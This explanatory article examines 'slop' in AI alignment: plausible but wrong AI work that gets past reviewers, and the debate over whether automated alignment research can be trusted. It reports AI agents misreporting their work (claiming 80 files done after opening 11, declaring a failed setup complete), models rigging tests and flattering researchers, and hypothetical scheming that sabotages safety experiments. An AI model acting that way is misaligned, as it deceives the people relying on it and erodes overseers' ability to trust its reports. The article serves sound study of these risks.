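# AI slop and the difficulty of verifying quality in AI alignment

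## What slop means and why it is hard to see

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, "slop" means AI output that looks acceptable on a quick inspection but is wrong, incomplete or useless. The word comes from complaints about junk on the internet, but alignment researchers use it for a narrower worry. Many of them hope to use AI systems to work out how to keep stronger AI systems safe, and someone will have to tell the good research from research that only looks good.

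A small case from office life illustrates most of the problem. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) recounts a story that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Fortune about a user of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, opening files and running programs. The user gave it 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the issues and fix what it could. The agent answered that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user looked closer and found that it had opened only 11.

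The anecdote was published third-hand, so it is no guide to how often such things happen, but it does show that reading a report may not reveal a fault in the work behind it. Anyone who judged this report by its completeness and finish would have accepted it. A second, slower reading might not have helped, because the work on the other 69 files was missing, and the user had to check what the agent had done to find that out. A shallow review judges how work looks without redoing it, testing it or tracing its claims, and slop is bad work that passes such a review. The same report can therefore be slop to a manager who skims it and a plain failure to a colleague who checks which files the agent opened.

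People rely on shallow reviews because they used to work fairly well. Someone who handed in an orderly report on 80 files had usually read them, since inventing the report would have been nearly as much work. A language model can produce such a report with almost no effort whether or not it has read the files, so an orderly report is no longer evidence of reading.

### From junk content to alignment

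*Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces the word "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. In the 2010s, posters on 4chan, an anonymous web forum, used it for films and other culture they thought lazily made. The term spread to AI pictures once image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. In May 2024, *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), discussed a social media post predicting that "slop" would become for AI content what "spam" is for email. His example was an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see attraction. Willison defines slop as AI content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", and he has insisted from the start that much AI output is neither. Cambridge added an AI sense in June 2025 and Merriam-Webster made "slop"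 its word of the year that December, and both dictionaries define it by low quality.

Public slop is often easy to recognise. Li and Banks read 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop and found that users recognised it mainly by visible defects, such as bodies merged from two species or a sign that reads "expror" instead of "exit". *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers et al., 2026) lists three properties that most slop shares. Two of them, little effort and mass production, concern how people make and spread it. The third is subtler than visible defects and more useful here. It is "superficial competence", the appearance of skill without substance.

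That trait is also central to "workslop", a term for AI slop in office work. Fortune (2025) quotes researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and the coaching company BetterUp, who describe workslop as AI-generated material that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task. In a Harvard Business Review passage reproduced by Willison (2025), Kate Niederhoffer and her co-authors write that workslop shifts effort to the receiver, who has to interpret, correct or redo the work, though this assumes that the receiver notices the problem.

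In January 2025, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) that slop is a greater danger from the first very capable AI systems than deliberate deception. He wrote that slop is hard to deal with because it "looks fine at first glance". Neither part of Willison's definition applies to slop in this sense, because the laboratory asked for the work and its researchers reviewed it but could not see what was wrong.

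### Poor thought and AI prose

Many people use "slop" to mean the style by which readers recognise a chatbot, with its recurring phrases, needless lists and even, faintly promotional tone. Text can have this style without poor thinking, as when a chatbot gives a tiresome explanation of a correct proof. Poor thinking without the style is more dangerous. Willison quotes the writer Thane Ruthenis on Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ruthenis found its summaries pleasant to read and at first thought them dense and intelligent, "not like typical AI slop at all", but most of them turned out to be slop underneath.

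For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in writing, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text slop. They sorted the answers into three categories: information utility (whether the text tells the reader anything relevant), information quality (whether that information is accurate and suitably balanced), and style (how the text reads). They also note that human writing can come across as slop, and that some AI writing does not.

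Three professional editors then judged whether news articles and answers to search questions were slop, before marking up each text in detail. Their overall verdicts barely agreed. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.11 and 0.01. Shaib and colleagues caution that kappa comes out low when a label is fairly rare, but a statistic that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed much more about which passages were bad, with between 64% and 80% of what they highlighted overlapping with a partner's highlights. So an overall impression that a text is slop seems unreliable even when it comes from professional editors, and asking where exactly the text goes wrong seems to work better.

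For alignment, the style of slop matters mainly as a sign of poor thinking. Readers who have learned to distrust the style will catch some of that thinking. If a developer trains the style out of a model without improving the thinking, those readers will catch less of it.

### Slop and its neighbours

Writers sometimes use "slop" interchangeably with other terms for AI systems going wrong. Those terms mostly refer to a kind of error or a cause, while "slop" refers to the outcome in which bad work gets past a reviewer.

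A **hallucination** is something a model makes up and presents as fact. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books that do not exist. According to Willison, nobody at the newspaper's owner had reviewed the section, which came from an outside supplier. Hallucinations become slop when nobody checks them, and checking these titles in a library catalogue would have taken a minute. Slop can also be free of hallucinations, since a research plan can be useless even if every sentence in it is true.

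**Sycophancy** is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Wentworth imagines an AI system that mostly comes up with clever arguments that the alignment team's favourite ideas will work. The team believes the arguments, but the ideas don't work. Sycophancy is an efficient way to produce slop because reviewers already want to accept the work before they review it.

In **reward hacking**, a model gets a high score from whatever grades its work without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent that cannot solve a problem may rig the tests so that they pass. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites attempts of this sort by a recent Claude model on coding tasks that had no solution. The result is slop if the reviewer looks only at the passed tests, but an ordinary failure if the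 trick is obvious to the first person who opens the code.

Reward hacking exploits a particular grader. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspects that current models have a broader tendency, which he calls **apparent-success-seeking**, to appear to have done well at the expense of doing well. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes telling an agent to set up some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt found the machines unusable and asked the agent about them, it turned out to have known about the failure. He does not think such behaviour is planned. He attributes it to a jumble of habits that did well in training, but says this is guesswork.

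Bowkis and colleagues define **scheming** as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, though some other writers reserve the word for a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. An AI system that deliberately spoiled a safety experiment so that researchers would overlook a flaw in its successor would be scheming. It would also be producing slop, because the write-up would have to look sound. But a system with no hidden objective can spoil the experiment in the same way by mistake. As Wentworth points out, a test that correctly finds no scheming therefore can't be used to judge whether the work is any good.

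All five can produce slop, and so can lack of skill, which may be the most common source. These causes are difficult to tell apart from the outside, even in work where right and wrong are clearest. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes AI agents that devise algorithms and try to prove them correct. When a proof failed, the researchers often could not tell whether the failure was an honest mistake, a shallow imitation of reasoning, or the result of training to look correct.

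The case of the 80 files is just as hard to diagnose, because the same behaviour can have a deep cause or a mundane one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field whom Nolan also interviewed, regards this sort of "laziness" as a form of reward hacking and traces it to misalignment, a mismatch between what a model does and what its developers or users intended. But when an engineer at the chip company AMD audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions in April 2026 and judged that the tool had become lazy, Anthropic blamed a range of programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

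### Graders

Some of these causes lie in how developers train a model. They first train it to predict text, using a very large collection of writing, and then train it further by reward. The model produces several answers to a task, a grader (a person, program or model) scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Over many rounds, the model drifts toward whatever scores well.

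Sometimes people grade the answers, either by rating them or by picking the better of two. Because people are slow and expensive, developers commonly train a second model to predict the human ratings and use it to score most of the answers. For other tasks, a program can do the grading by running the model's code against tests or comparing a final number with the known solution. Fatigue and good prose don't affect an automatic check, but it checks only what somebody wrote it to check.

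In both arrangements the adjustment depends only on the score. If the grader rewards something that has little to do with quality, the model learns to produce it, even if nobody intended that. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders tended to reward longer answers, which looked more thorough, and so models learned to write them. Long answers are expensive to generate, so developers then rewarded brevity. When they push too hard for it, Singhal says, models start to do less than the user asked for without saying so.

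### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to check

How far a grader can go wrong depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues use a scale from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. At one end are crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. They have clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

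It is tempting to run "fuzzy" together with "hard to check", but they are different properties. Take the question whether a picture contains a bus. Nobody can write down an exact rule for what counts as a bus in a photograph, which makes the task fuzzy, and yet almost anyone can judge the answer at a glance. People's ratings are a perfectly good training signal here. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same class. (The three editors who could not agree on what was slop are a reason to wonder about that, though disagreement alone does not prove that their judgement was unsound.)

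In the sense that matters for alignment, a task is hard to check when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and one of their examples is judging how much an experiment on today's models reveals about a more capable successor. Adding reviewers does not remove systematic errors. Suppose each reviewer's error is b + e, where b is a bias that all the reviewers share and e is noise that is independent between reviewers. Averaging the verdicts of n reviewers divides the variance of the noise by n, so with enough reviewers the noise nearly disappears, but b stays the same. A hundred reviewers with the same bias will agree with one another and be wrong, and a model trained on their ratings will learn that bias. Bowkis and colleagues give a human precedent, the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists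 supposed was the medium that light travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it on little evidence, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and then Einstein's theory of 1905 dislodged it.

Slop can thus get through for two different reasons. The first is that nobody checks the work. Anybody could look up whether the agent had opened each of the 80 files, so more diligence, or a short program that counts opened files, is enough to catch a false report like that one. The second is that the reviewers' best judgement is wrong, so on a hard-to-check task even diligent reviewers can pass bad work.

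Scalable oversight methods help a weaker judge supervise work it could not assess unaided. Most either split a large judgement into smaller ones the judge can handle, or have AI systems criticise and argue over the work while the judge watches.

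## The case that convincing but wrong alignment work is the main danger

In most fields, bad research that gets past its reviewers does limited harm because somebody usually finds the error later. People who regard slop as the main danger from AI worry that errors in alignment research may be found too late. For example, a company might rely on AI-generated research to conclude that a much more powerful system will be safe, build the system, and turn out to be wrong.

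Wentworth made this argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* to criticise a neighbouring field, AI control, which studies safety measures meant to prevent disaster even if an AI system deliberately tries to subvert them. Wentworth says control research deals only with deliberate subversion by "early transformative AI", the first systems that can greatly speed up research, which he pictures as roughly human in ability. He thinks most of the risk comes later, from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On that view, the early systems matter mainly because of the research they do on making superintelligence safe, and the main concern is whether that research is good.

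### The premises

The argument has several versions, which together depend on six premises. Researchers can test some of these premises now, while others are bets about the future.

1. Superintelligence will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems, and nobody yet knows how. This is a judgement about the future, and Bowkis and colleagues note that people dispute how large the risk is.
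2. Developers will hand much of that work to earlier AI systems. This is a claim about companies' plans, and it looks true. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, calls automating safety research the main plan of many AI companies.
3. Some of the work will be wrong in ways that do not show. Anyone can check this for today's models. For later ones it is an extrapolation.
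4. The developer's reviewers will miss errors that matter. Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors in work where somebody knows the right answer, but they then have to guess how far the result carries over to superintelligence.
5. The developer will trust the work and build the stronger system. This is a judgement about how people in a company would behave. It fails if they heavily discount AI-generated research, as one commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues expects them to.
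6. Catastrophe is more likely to come about in this way than through scheming by the early systems. This compares two forecasts, and no experiment on present models could settle it alone.

Someone can accept every premise except the last and still think scheming is the greater danger. Only Wentworth defends that premise outright. The alignment researcher Abram Demski calls it plausible in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). Bowkis and colleagues don't compare slop with scheming, and argue only that slop could lead to disaster even if the AI systems doing the research are not scheming.

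Wentworth's support for the comparison is fairly thin. He says many researchers put the probability of catastrophe between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think early transformative AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for scheming and thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere, but he gives no matching figure for slop. In the comments he adds that scheming may not arise at that stage, or that developers may be able to catch it just by reading the model's written reasoning. He also thinks that if slop and scheming both stayed at their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment. About eight months later he wrote that he and Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, had identified their disagreement about scheming but had never argued it out.

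### How the failure would happen

In the version Wentworth considers most typical, a laboratory builds an early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks the AI how to make superintelligence safe. The AI's proposal contains slop. The team has experience only with much weaker systems and cannot test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". The proposal looks fine, so the laboratory adopts it and lets the AI improve itself further. If anyone later notices the mistake, it is too late to correct.

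Several variants have the same outcome, and in three of them the AI's work is not the cause. The laboratory never asks for help with superintelligence, or it keeps its alignment team mainly for show, or it receives a good solution but implements a simplified version that doesn't work. A commenter objected that these are failures of leadership, which technical research cannot prevent. Wentworth replied that such research can help a good deal, because executives, regulators and middling researchers all find it easier to get things right in a well-understood field such as electrical engineering.

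He may be right about that, but including these variants means he is comparing scheming by early AI with nearly every other way of leaving the problem unsolved, including human incompetence at science. His ranking could therefore be right even if slop alone were a smaller danger than scheming.

In other variants, the AI's work is flawed but the team has some reason to feel reassured. In one, the AI is sycophantic and the researchers mistake its agreement for a second opinion. In another, someone asks the AI to attack its own proposal, or to supply evidence that the proposal will work. Wentworth expects this to produce arguments that sound good to those researchers but have "subtle and lethal loopholes". He reasons that an argument the researchers will accept is much easier to find than a real solution, so an AI searching for something to satisfy them will find such an argument first. Asking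 for criticism doesn't help if the same people decide whether the criticism was thorough and whether the AI has answered it.

A researcher might also try to test whether the AI is really solving hard problems but end up measuring something else. Wentworth thinks this usually happens to experiments in a field that nobody understands deeply. Suppose the test consists of research problems with published answers. A high score could mean that the AI is good at research, or that it is good at the kind of problem for which its trainers had answers, and aligning superintelligence is not that kind of problem.

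### Slop in one field, discoveries in another

Wentworth expects that AIs capable of transforming research will produce slop in alignment, even as they make breakthroughs in other fields that anyone can verify. He said this in reply to a commenter who asked whether people wouldn't first see such systems solve old puzzles in physics or biology.

He gives two main reasons. First, today's models do their most impressive work in programming and mathematics competitions, where checking is easiest, and get worse as checking gets harder. Second, training by reward pushes models toward convincing but wrong work, because an answer that exploits the graders' biases can score higher than a good one. A model that has learned a mistake from its graders will repeat it however many times someone rephrases the question.

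The model also doesn't have to detect that its work is poor. Wentworth imagines a language model trained only to predict text. One prompt might lead it to write first-rate alignment research, while another leads it to write what a mediocre researcher would have written. Predicting a mediocre researcher's words doesn't require the model to take into account that better work exists.

Good results on hard-to-check tasks would weaken Wentworth's argument if later answers showed that the AI had been right. A run of real discoveries in physics wouldn't, because he predicts one. He also cautions that trends in today's models would be much weaker evidence about a system built on a different idea. His best guess in early 2025 was that strong AI still needed a new idea as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models.

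One objection is that an AI whose safety ideas sound good but don't work might have equally useless ideas for building a stronger AI, in which case no superintelligence would follow. Demski answers that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. A developer who tries a change to an AI system soon sees its immediate effects, so it can discard changes that fail and train the AI on the results. Long-term effects are harder to check. An AI could therefore become quite good at making its successor more capable while remaining unreliable about what the successor will eventually do.

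In his illustration, a future model called GPT7 proposes safety measures that are inadequate but superhumanly convincing. The measures become the standard approach, companies keep scaling up, and the resulting superintelligence is a schemer. Slop and scheming can therefore both contribute to the same disaster, when slop from an early system lets a later, scheming one through. Wentworth counts this case as slop in his comparison, because only the later system schemes.

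### Convincingness over correctness

Demski accepts that models are improving in a broad sense, but writes that they still show "a very high preference for convincingness over correctness" when the two conflict.

His evidence comes from trying to use models in his own mathematical research. When he describes a technical problem and asks for a solution, he gets a proof that looks plausible at first, but close analysis shows that one step assumes the result being proved. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, was the first whose proofs briefly fooled him. Proofs from o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, looked more convincing, and he needed longer to find the holes. He had gotten into the habit of not reading the output at all.

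The kind of error puzzled him more than the fact that there were errors. He reasoned that a model that can discuss established mathematics fluently should be able to write valid steps, so when a proof is beyond it, it should produce mostly valid steps that never reach the conclusion. Instead, he got proofs that reached the conclusion through a clever false step. He can think of several explanations and does not know which is correct.

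These are one researcher's impressions of models that are now about two years old, and he gives no counts. They also fit a less worrying explanation: if a model makes fewer mistakes, those that remain will tend to be subtle, so a reader will take longer to find them even if the model has no tendency to make its work look right.

A little arithmetic separates the cheerful explanation from the worrying one. Let g be the share of a model's answers that are good, and let f be the false-pass rate, the share of bad answers that a reviewer lets through. If the reviewer passes every good answer, then the share of passed answers that are bad is

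(1 − g)f / (g + (1 − g)f).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are good and a reviewer accepts all of those and 10% of the bad ones. About 9% of the accepted answers are then bad. Now suppose that a better model gets 70% right, but its errors are subtle enough that half of them get through. The bad share of accepted answers rises to about 18%. If only 20% of its errors got through, the share would fall to about 8%. Demski worries that progress will look like the 18% case, with convincingness outpacing truthfulness, as he describes it in the comments. The time he spent hunting for holes is evidence that a larger share of bad answers now gets through. To know whether accepted work got worse, one would also need to know what share of all the answers is good.

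Demski points out that when a model gives him a mathematical proof, he can ask for a version that a computer can check, and count the proof as a failure if the model cannot supply one. There is no equivalent check for claims about how a future AI system will behave.

Demski describes watching a developer discover a tool that was supposed to build a whole application from a single prompt. The developer tried a few simple examples and called it magic, but grew less excited over the next few hours and eventually concluded that the makers had optimised the tool for the examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to keep up the good impression for days and weeks, and eventually for months or years, by getting better at satisfying whatever feedback they receive without getting better at unfamiliar problems. He calls the whole essay conjectural.

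Demski's position also depends on developers being willing to listen. He thinks an early AI that answered "I don't know" would be much safer than one that produced convincing slop, but concedes that this makes no difference if the laboratory would press ahead regardless. (His remedies aim at making models reason more coherently.)

### Why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues make assumptions that favour the developer. They suppose that the first AI research agents are not scheming, and they set aside the possibility that the research fails to find a solution, since the developer would at least know it had failed. They focus on the remaining possibility, that the work looks compelling but contains critical errors nobody has noticed.

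In the programme they describe, each generation of agents works with human researchers to produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the system, and it then helps to assess its own successor. Wentworth likewise extends his two-stage model to a chain of increasingly powerful AIs, each of which has to get the next one to do sound alignment work. Small risks add up along such a chain. If each handover had an independent 5% chance of a serious unnoticed error, ten handovers would all go well only about 60% of the time.

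Errors can enter even when humans make the big decisions. An agent asked to test a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model did, even though the task seems well defined. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, makes the same point in *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. An agent writing code for an experiment makes dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns to flag, and checking them all is impractical.

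Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that two developers published about their own models as evidence that current models already make this kind of error. On coding tasks that have no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures support the premise that models present bad work as good, but not the premise that reviewers will miss it, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and so could recognise every claim of success as false. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

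Human researchers make mistakes too, so this argument depends on mistakes in AI-produced research being harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they might be.

One is optimisation pressure, because training on human approval removes only the errors that human graders notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, reviewers would notice 50 of them, and training eliminates 45 of those 50. The model now makes 55 errors, and reviewers will miss 50 of them, the same number as before. The stronger claim is that training also creates hidden errors, because on a hard-to-check task a convincing wrong answer can score better than an honest admission of failure. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so the paper claims only that AI research is under more of this pressure, which experiments on today's models can test.

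Agents may also make alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The paper's example is an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it, but there are less obvious versions. Language models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very slight clues, so an agent might give away a test's purpose through its writing style, where no human reviewer would check. Researchers can also look for alien mistakes in current systems, but they can infer little from the ones they find about how many they have missed.

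A third reason is that AI research is more correlated than human research. Different human groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and Pfau argues that this makes science reliable more than anyone's individual judgement does. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the work in a field, they will tend to share blind spots, and a replication by another copy may repeat the original error. These blind spots add to the biases that human reviewers already share. Researchers can measure how strongly models' errors overlap, but combining correlated results into one safety assessment is a separate problem.

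The volume of research makes this worse. Agents can produce far more research than people can, so even if the error rate stays the same, there will be more errors in total, and reviewers will feel pressure to read faster. A safety assessment that draws on thousands of results also has room for many more hidden connections between them than one based on twenty. Some errors will also spread. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents eventually to invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that tries to improve the score. The severity of these problems depends partly on the developer, which could produce less research or wait for reviewers to catch up.

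The last reason is the most speculative. Solutions for superintelligence might rest on arguments that humans cannot follow, because they use concepts foreign to human thinking or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from enormous amounts of data. No reviewer could find an error in such an argument by reading it. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that much of today's alignment research instead resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues place the problem later, when agents write the safety assessments themselves and gradually drift toward concepts that their human readers do not know.

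## Three opposing views of the problem

Critics dispute different parts of the slop argument. Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith accept that developers will hand alignment research to AI systems, and they think people can check the results well enough for this to be worthwhile. Other critics think an AI that produces slop is just a weak AI, so the problem either isn't special or will fade as models improve. Buck Shlegeris accepts much of what Wentworth says about the limits of control research, but still wants a large share of the field's effort to go into preventing scheming.

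### Checking the work well enough

The plan to automate alignment research owes much to a March 2022 post on Leike's blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In it, Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing a start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product. He meant an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

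Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human researchers, since it could work faster than they do and try many more ideas at once. Nor would it have to be aligned in every respect. An assistant with no access to the open internet that kept back some of what it knew could still be useful if it sometimes had a good idea. People would do the sorting. Leike finds it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to have one, and he wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. (If the judges have a blind spot, a million ideas also give a convincing bad one a million chances to turn up.)

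His best argument is that if people cannot tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, even with AI help, they will also struggle to adopt good proposals from human researchers. So anyone who thinks checking the AI's work is hopeless needs a reason to think that human work is safer. Bowkis and colleagues try to give one by arguing that errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research.

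Leike acknowledged that a system that speeds up alignment research might speed up AI progress in general even more, because most of the work in empirical alignment research is ordinary machine learning. But he thought machine learning research would very likely be automated anyway.

In 2023 OpenAI took up the idea. Leike and Ilya Sutskever led its Superalignment team, which aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*). The team later collapsed, but Leike, now at Anthropic, kept the plan. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, January 2026), he wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment, mainly because fairly simple changes to training had made recent models behave much better in automated tests.

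In the same post, Leike concedes that the field is still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. When they no longer can, he expects developers to feel as if they were raising the score on a test they cannot see and do not fully trust, which he calls an unsolved problem. He also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which he says include automated alignment research, even though his team's scalable oversight research focused on such tasks for much of 2025.

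He thinks the plan can survive this because developers only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. That model can then work on aligning superintelligence. Alignment is the developers' own field, so they will be able to understand what a human-level researcher is doing. Some parts of alignment research also have measures of success that an AI can work to improve. For instance, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports that automated researchers significantly reduced ten measurable failures.

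Leike suggests workarounds for judgements that nobody can measure. Developers could train a model on examples of good research taste, the sense of which questions and results matter. They could also let models try many things, filter the findings, and ask for repeated replications of the most interesting ones. Even if none of this worked, he argues, automating the engineering would still help a great deal, because decisions of taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. But time is a poor measure of how much these decisions matter, since a researcher can choose the wrong experiment in five minutes and spend a month running it.

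Leike mentions an informal poll from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, in which managers on the alignment side were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The managers clearly find the tools useful, but they would presumably give the same answer if they were failing to notice slop.

In a comment on the post, Pfau worried about shared blind spots and the many small choices that nobody checks. Leike answered that most of those choices don't matter much. He also expects a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can change their instructions to the models when errors recur. This would work for errors that people notice, but it leaves the disagreement mostly unresolved because Pfau's worries are about errors that people miss.

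Pfau then raised a problem that reading individual papers would not solve. A model that does many papers' worth of research in a week will develop a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, much as senior scientists do, but may be unable to explain it. If it can't, developers must either let that sense guide the research without understanding it or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

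Bowkis and colleagues point out that even correct research can lead to a wrong conclusion if someone combines it badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten studies alone would double the odds that a new system is safe. If the studies are independent, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten came out well because of one shared assumption, they provide little more evidence than a single study, and the right factor is close to 2. Somebody could read all ten carefully without finding an error in any of them.

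### Carlsmith's two kinds of check

In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith adopts Leike's target and examines in more detail what checking involves. Reviewers can evaluate the output, for example by going through the proof or rerunning the experiment, or they can evaluate the process that produced it. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon's plan can still ask about the surgeon's training and past results. Similarly, developers can study how an AI was trained, how it behaves on questions with known answers, and whether its internal workings suggest that it is trying. Such evidence could justify some trust in an argument that no reviewer can fully assess.

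He expects the most trouble with conceptual research, by which he means work that experiments and formal methods do little to test. Relativity does not count, however much thought it required, because physicists could test Einstein's predictions and check his mathematics.

Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical research first. Large numbers of automated experimenters could improve the tools for both kinds of check by finding better ways to help people judge arguments and to see what goes on inside a model. Developers would then use those tools on conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build Leike's minimal product without any major conceptual advance that people can't test by checking its predictions. Human review need not delay the process either, since people could read the research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

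A commenter on the essay objected that empirical science is already full of conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb small signalling molecules and found two figures, about 10 milliseconds and about 1 millisecond. Repeating the two experiments would only confirm both figures. One team had probably made an unstated assumption, apparently that molecules were back inside a cell as soon as they had left the gap between two cells.

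Carlsmith replied that scientists could probably test this explanation if an AI proposed it. The commenter was more worried about an AI that proposes nothing. A researcher who asks an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea can usually check an idea the AI names, but if the AI says the paper looks good, the researcher has no comparable way to confirm that nothing is missing.

This seems to be the best reply to Carlsmith's plan, because a safety assessment is largely a claim that nobody has overlooked anything important. Carlsmith answered that, as long as the AIs aren't scheming, people in every field who want good suggestions from AI will face the same difficulty, so there must be some further reason to think alignment is harder. He does think it very possible that capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, is inherently easier to automate than alignment research.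 This is one reason he wants developers to restrain capabilities whether or not alignment research can be automated.

### Slop as weak AI

Demski treats an AI's power and its tendency to produce slop as separate matters. A commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* disagreed, arguing that an AI whose proposals sound good but don't work is an AI that doesn't work very well, and that any hidden brilliance makes no practical difference.

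If slop is only a result of weak AI, as this objection holds, then people who want to reduce slop are asking for stronger AI and hoping that it can solve alignment before it can take over. The commenter remarked that researchers who want better assistants could hibernate for six months and wake up to find them, but that this would not improve their chances.

The commenter thinks slop hardly affects the danger. They argue that building any superintelligence is easier than building an aligned one, partly because developers can proceed by trial and error, so developers will be able to do it before anyone has a plan for alignment. If they ask an early AI for a plan, it may produce convincing nonsense, say "I don't know", or sabotage the work, but in each case somebody will build superintelligence anyway. People can also fool themselves without AI's help. The commenter gives the example of Yann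 LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who they think already believes, wrongly, that he has solved the alignment problem.

Demski does not accept that power and slop form a single scale, because an AI can be strong where it gets good feedback and unreliable where it has to extrapolate. He concedes more about "I don't know", since he thinks an honest admission helps only where the laboratory would listen to it. The disagreement is over the probability h that a laboratory which would have acted on convincing slop holds off when its AI admits that it has no solution. Replacing the slop with an honest admission would prevent a fraction h of the disasters that slop would have caused, at least while competitors hold off too. The commenter in effect puts h near zero and Demski puts it higher, but neither offers much evidence, and none of the research on AI errors would supply any. A commenter on Wentworth's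 post thinks the AIs themselves might raise h by producing evidence of the dangers that is convincing enough to make people act more cautiously.

### Commercial pressure

One would expect companies to get rid of slop, because it wastes their customers' time and slows their own research. Demand for better AI also extends well beyond tasks that are easy to check. Carlsmith and the commenter with the nerve-cell example agreed that the market will push companies to make AI good at conceptual thinking, because ordinary science needs it. A drug company, for example, would pay for an AI that notices when an experiment measures the wrong thing.

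Greenblatt expects quite a lot from this pressure. In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year developers would greatly reduce the behaviour he had seen, or that it would at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear in that time. The forecasts apply to tasks that stretch the models of 2027 as far as his own tasks stretched those of 2026, so getting better at the old tasks would not be enough to fulfil them.

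He is much less hopeful about tasks that are very difficult to check. On these tasks, experts often disagree, automatic tests are no use, the ideas may be confusing, and checking may be hardly easier than doing the work. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist there. With less confidence, he also expects it on tasks where a fairly quick review by an expert with AI assistance is not enough. His hopeful and pessimistic forecasts could both come true, in which case most users would see the problem vanish while it continued in alignment research.

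How much commercial incentives help safety research will depend on how companies respond to them. If companies collect good training data for the easily verified tasks that matter to AI development, or make their models extremely good at raising measurable scores, hard-to-check safety work may improve very little. Oversight methods for tasks on which people mostly agree would help with some of this work. Greenblatt thinks that general methods for making good behaviour carry over to new kinds of task would solve most or all of the problem, provided the AIs were not scheming. Overall, he thinks commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch".

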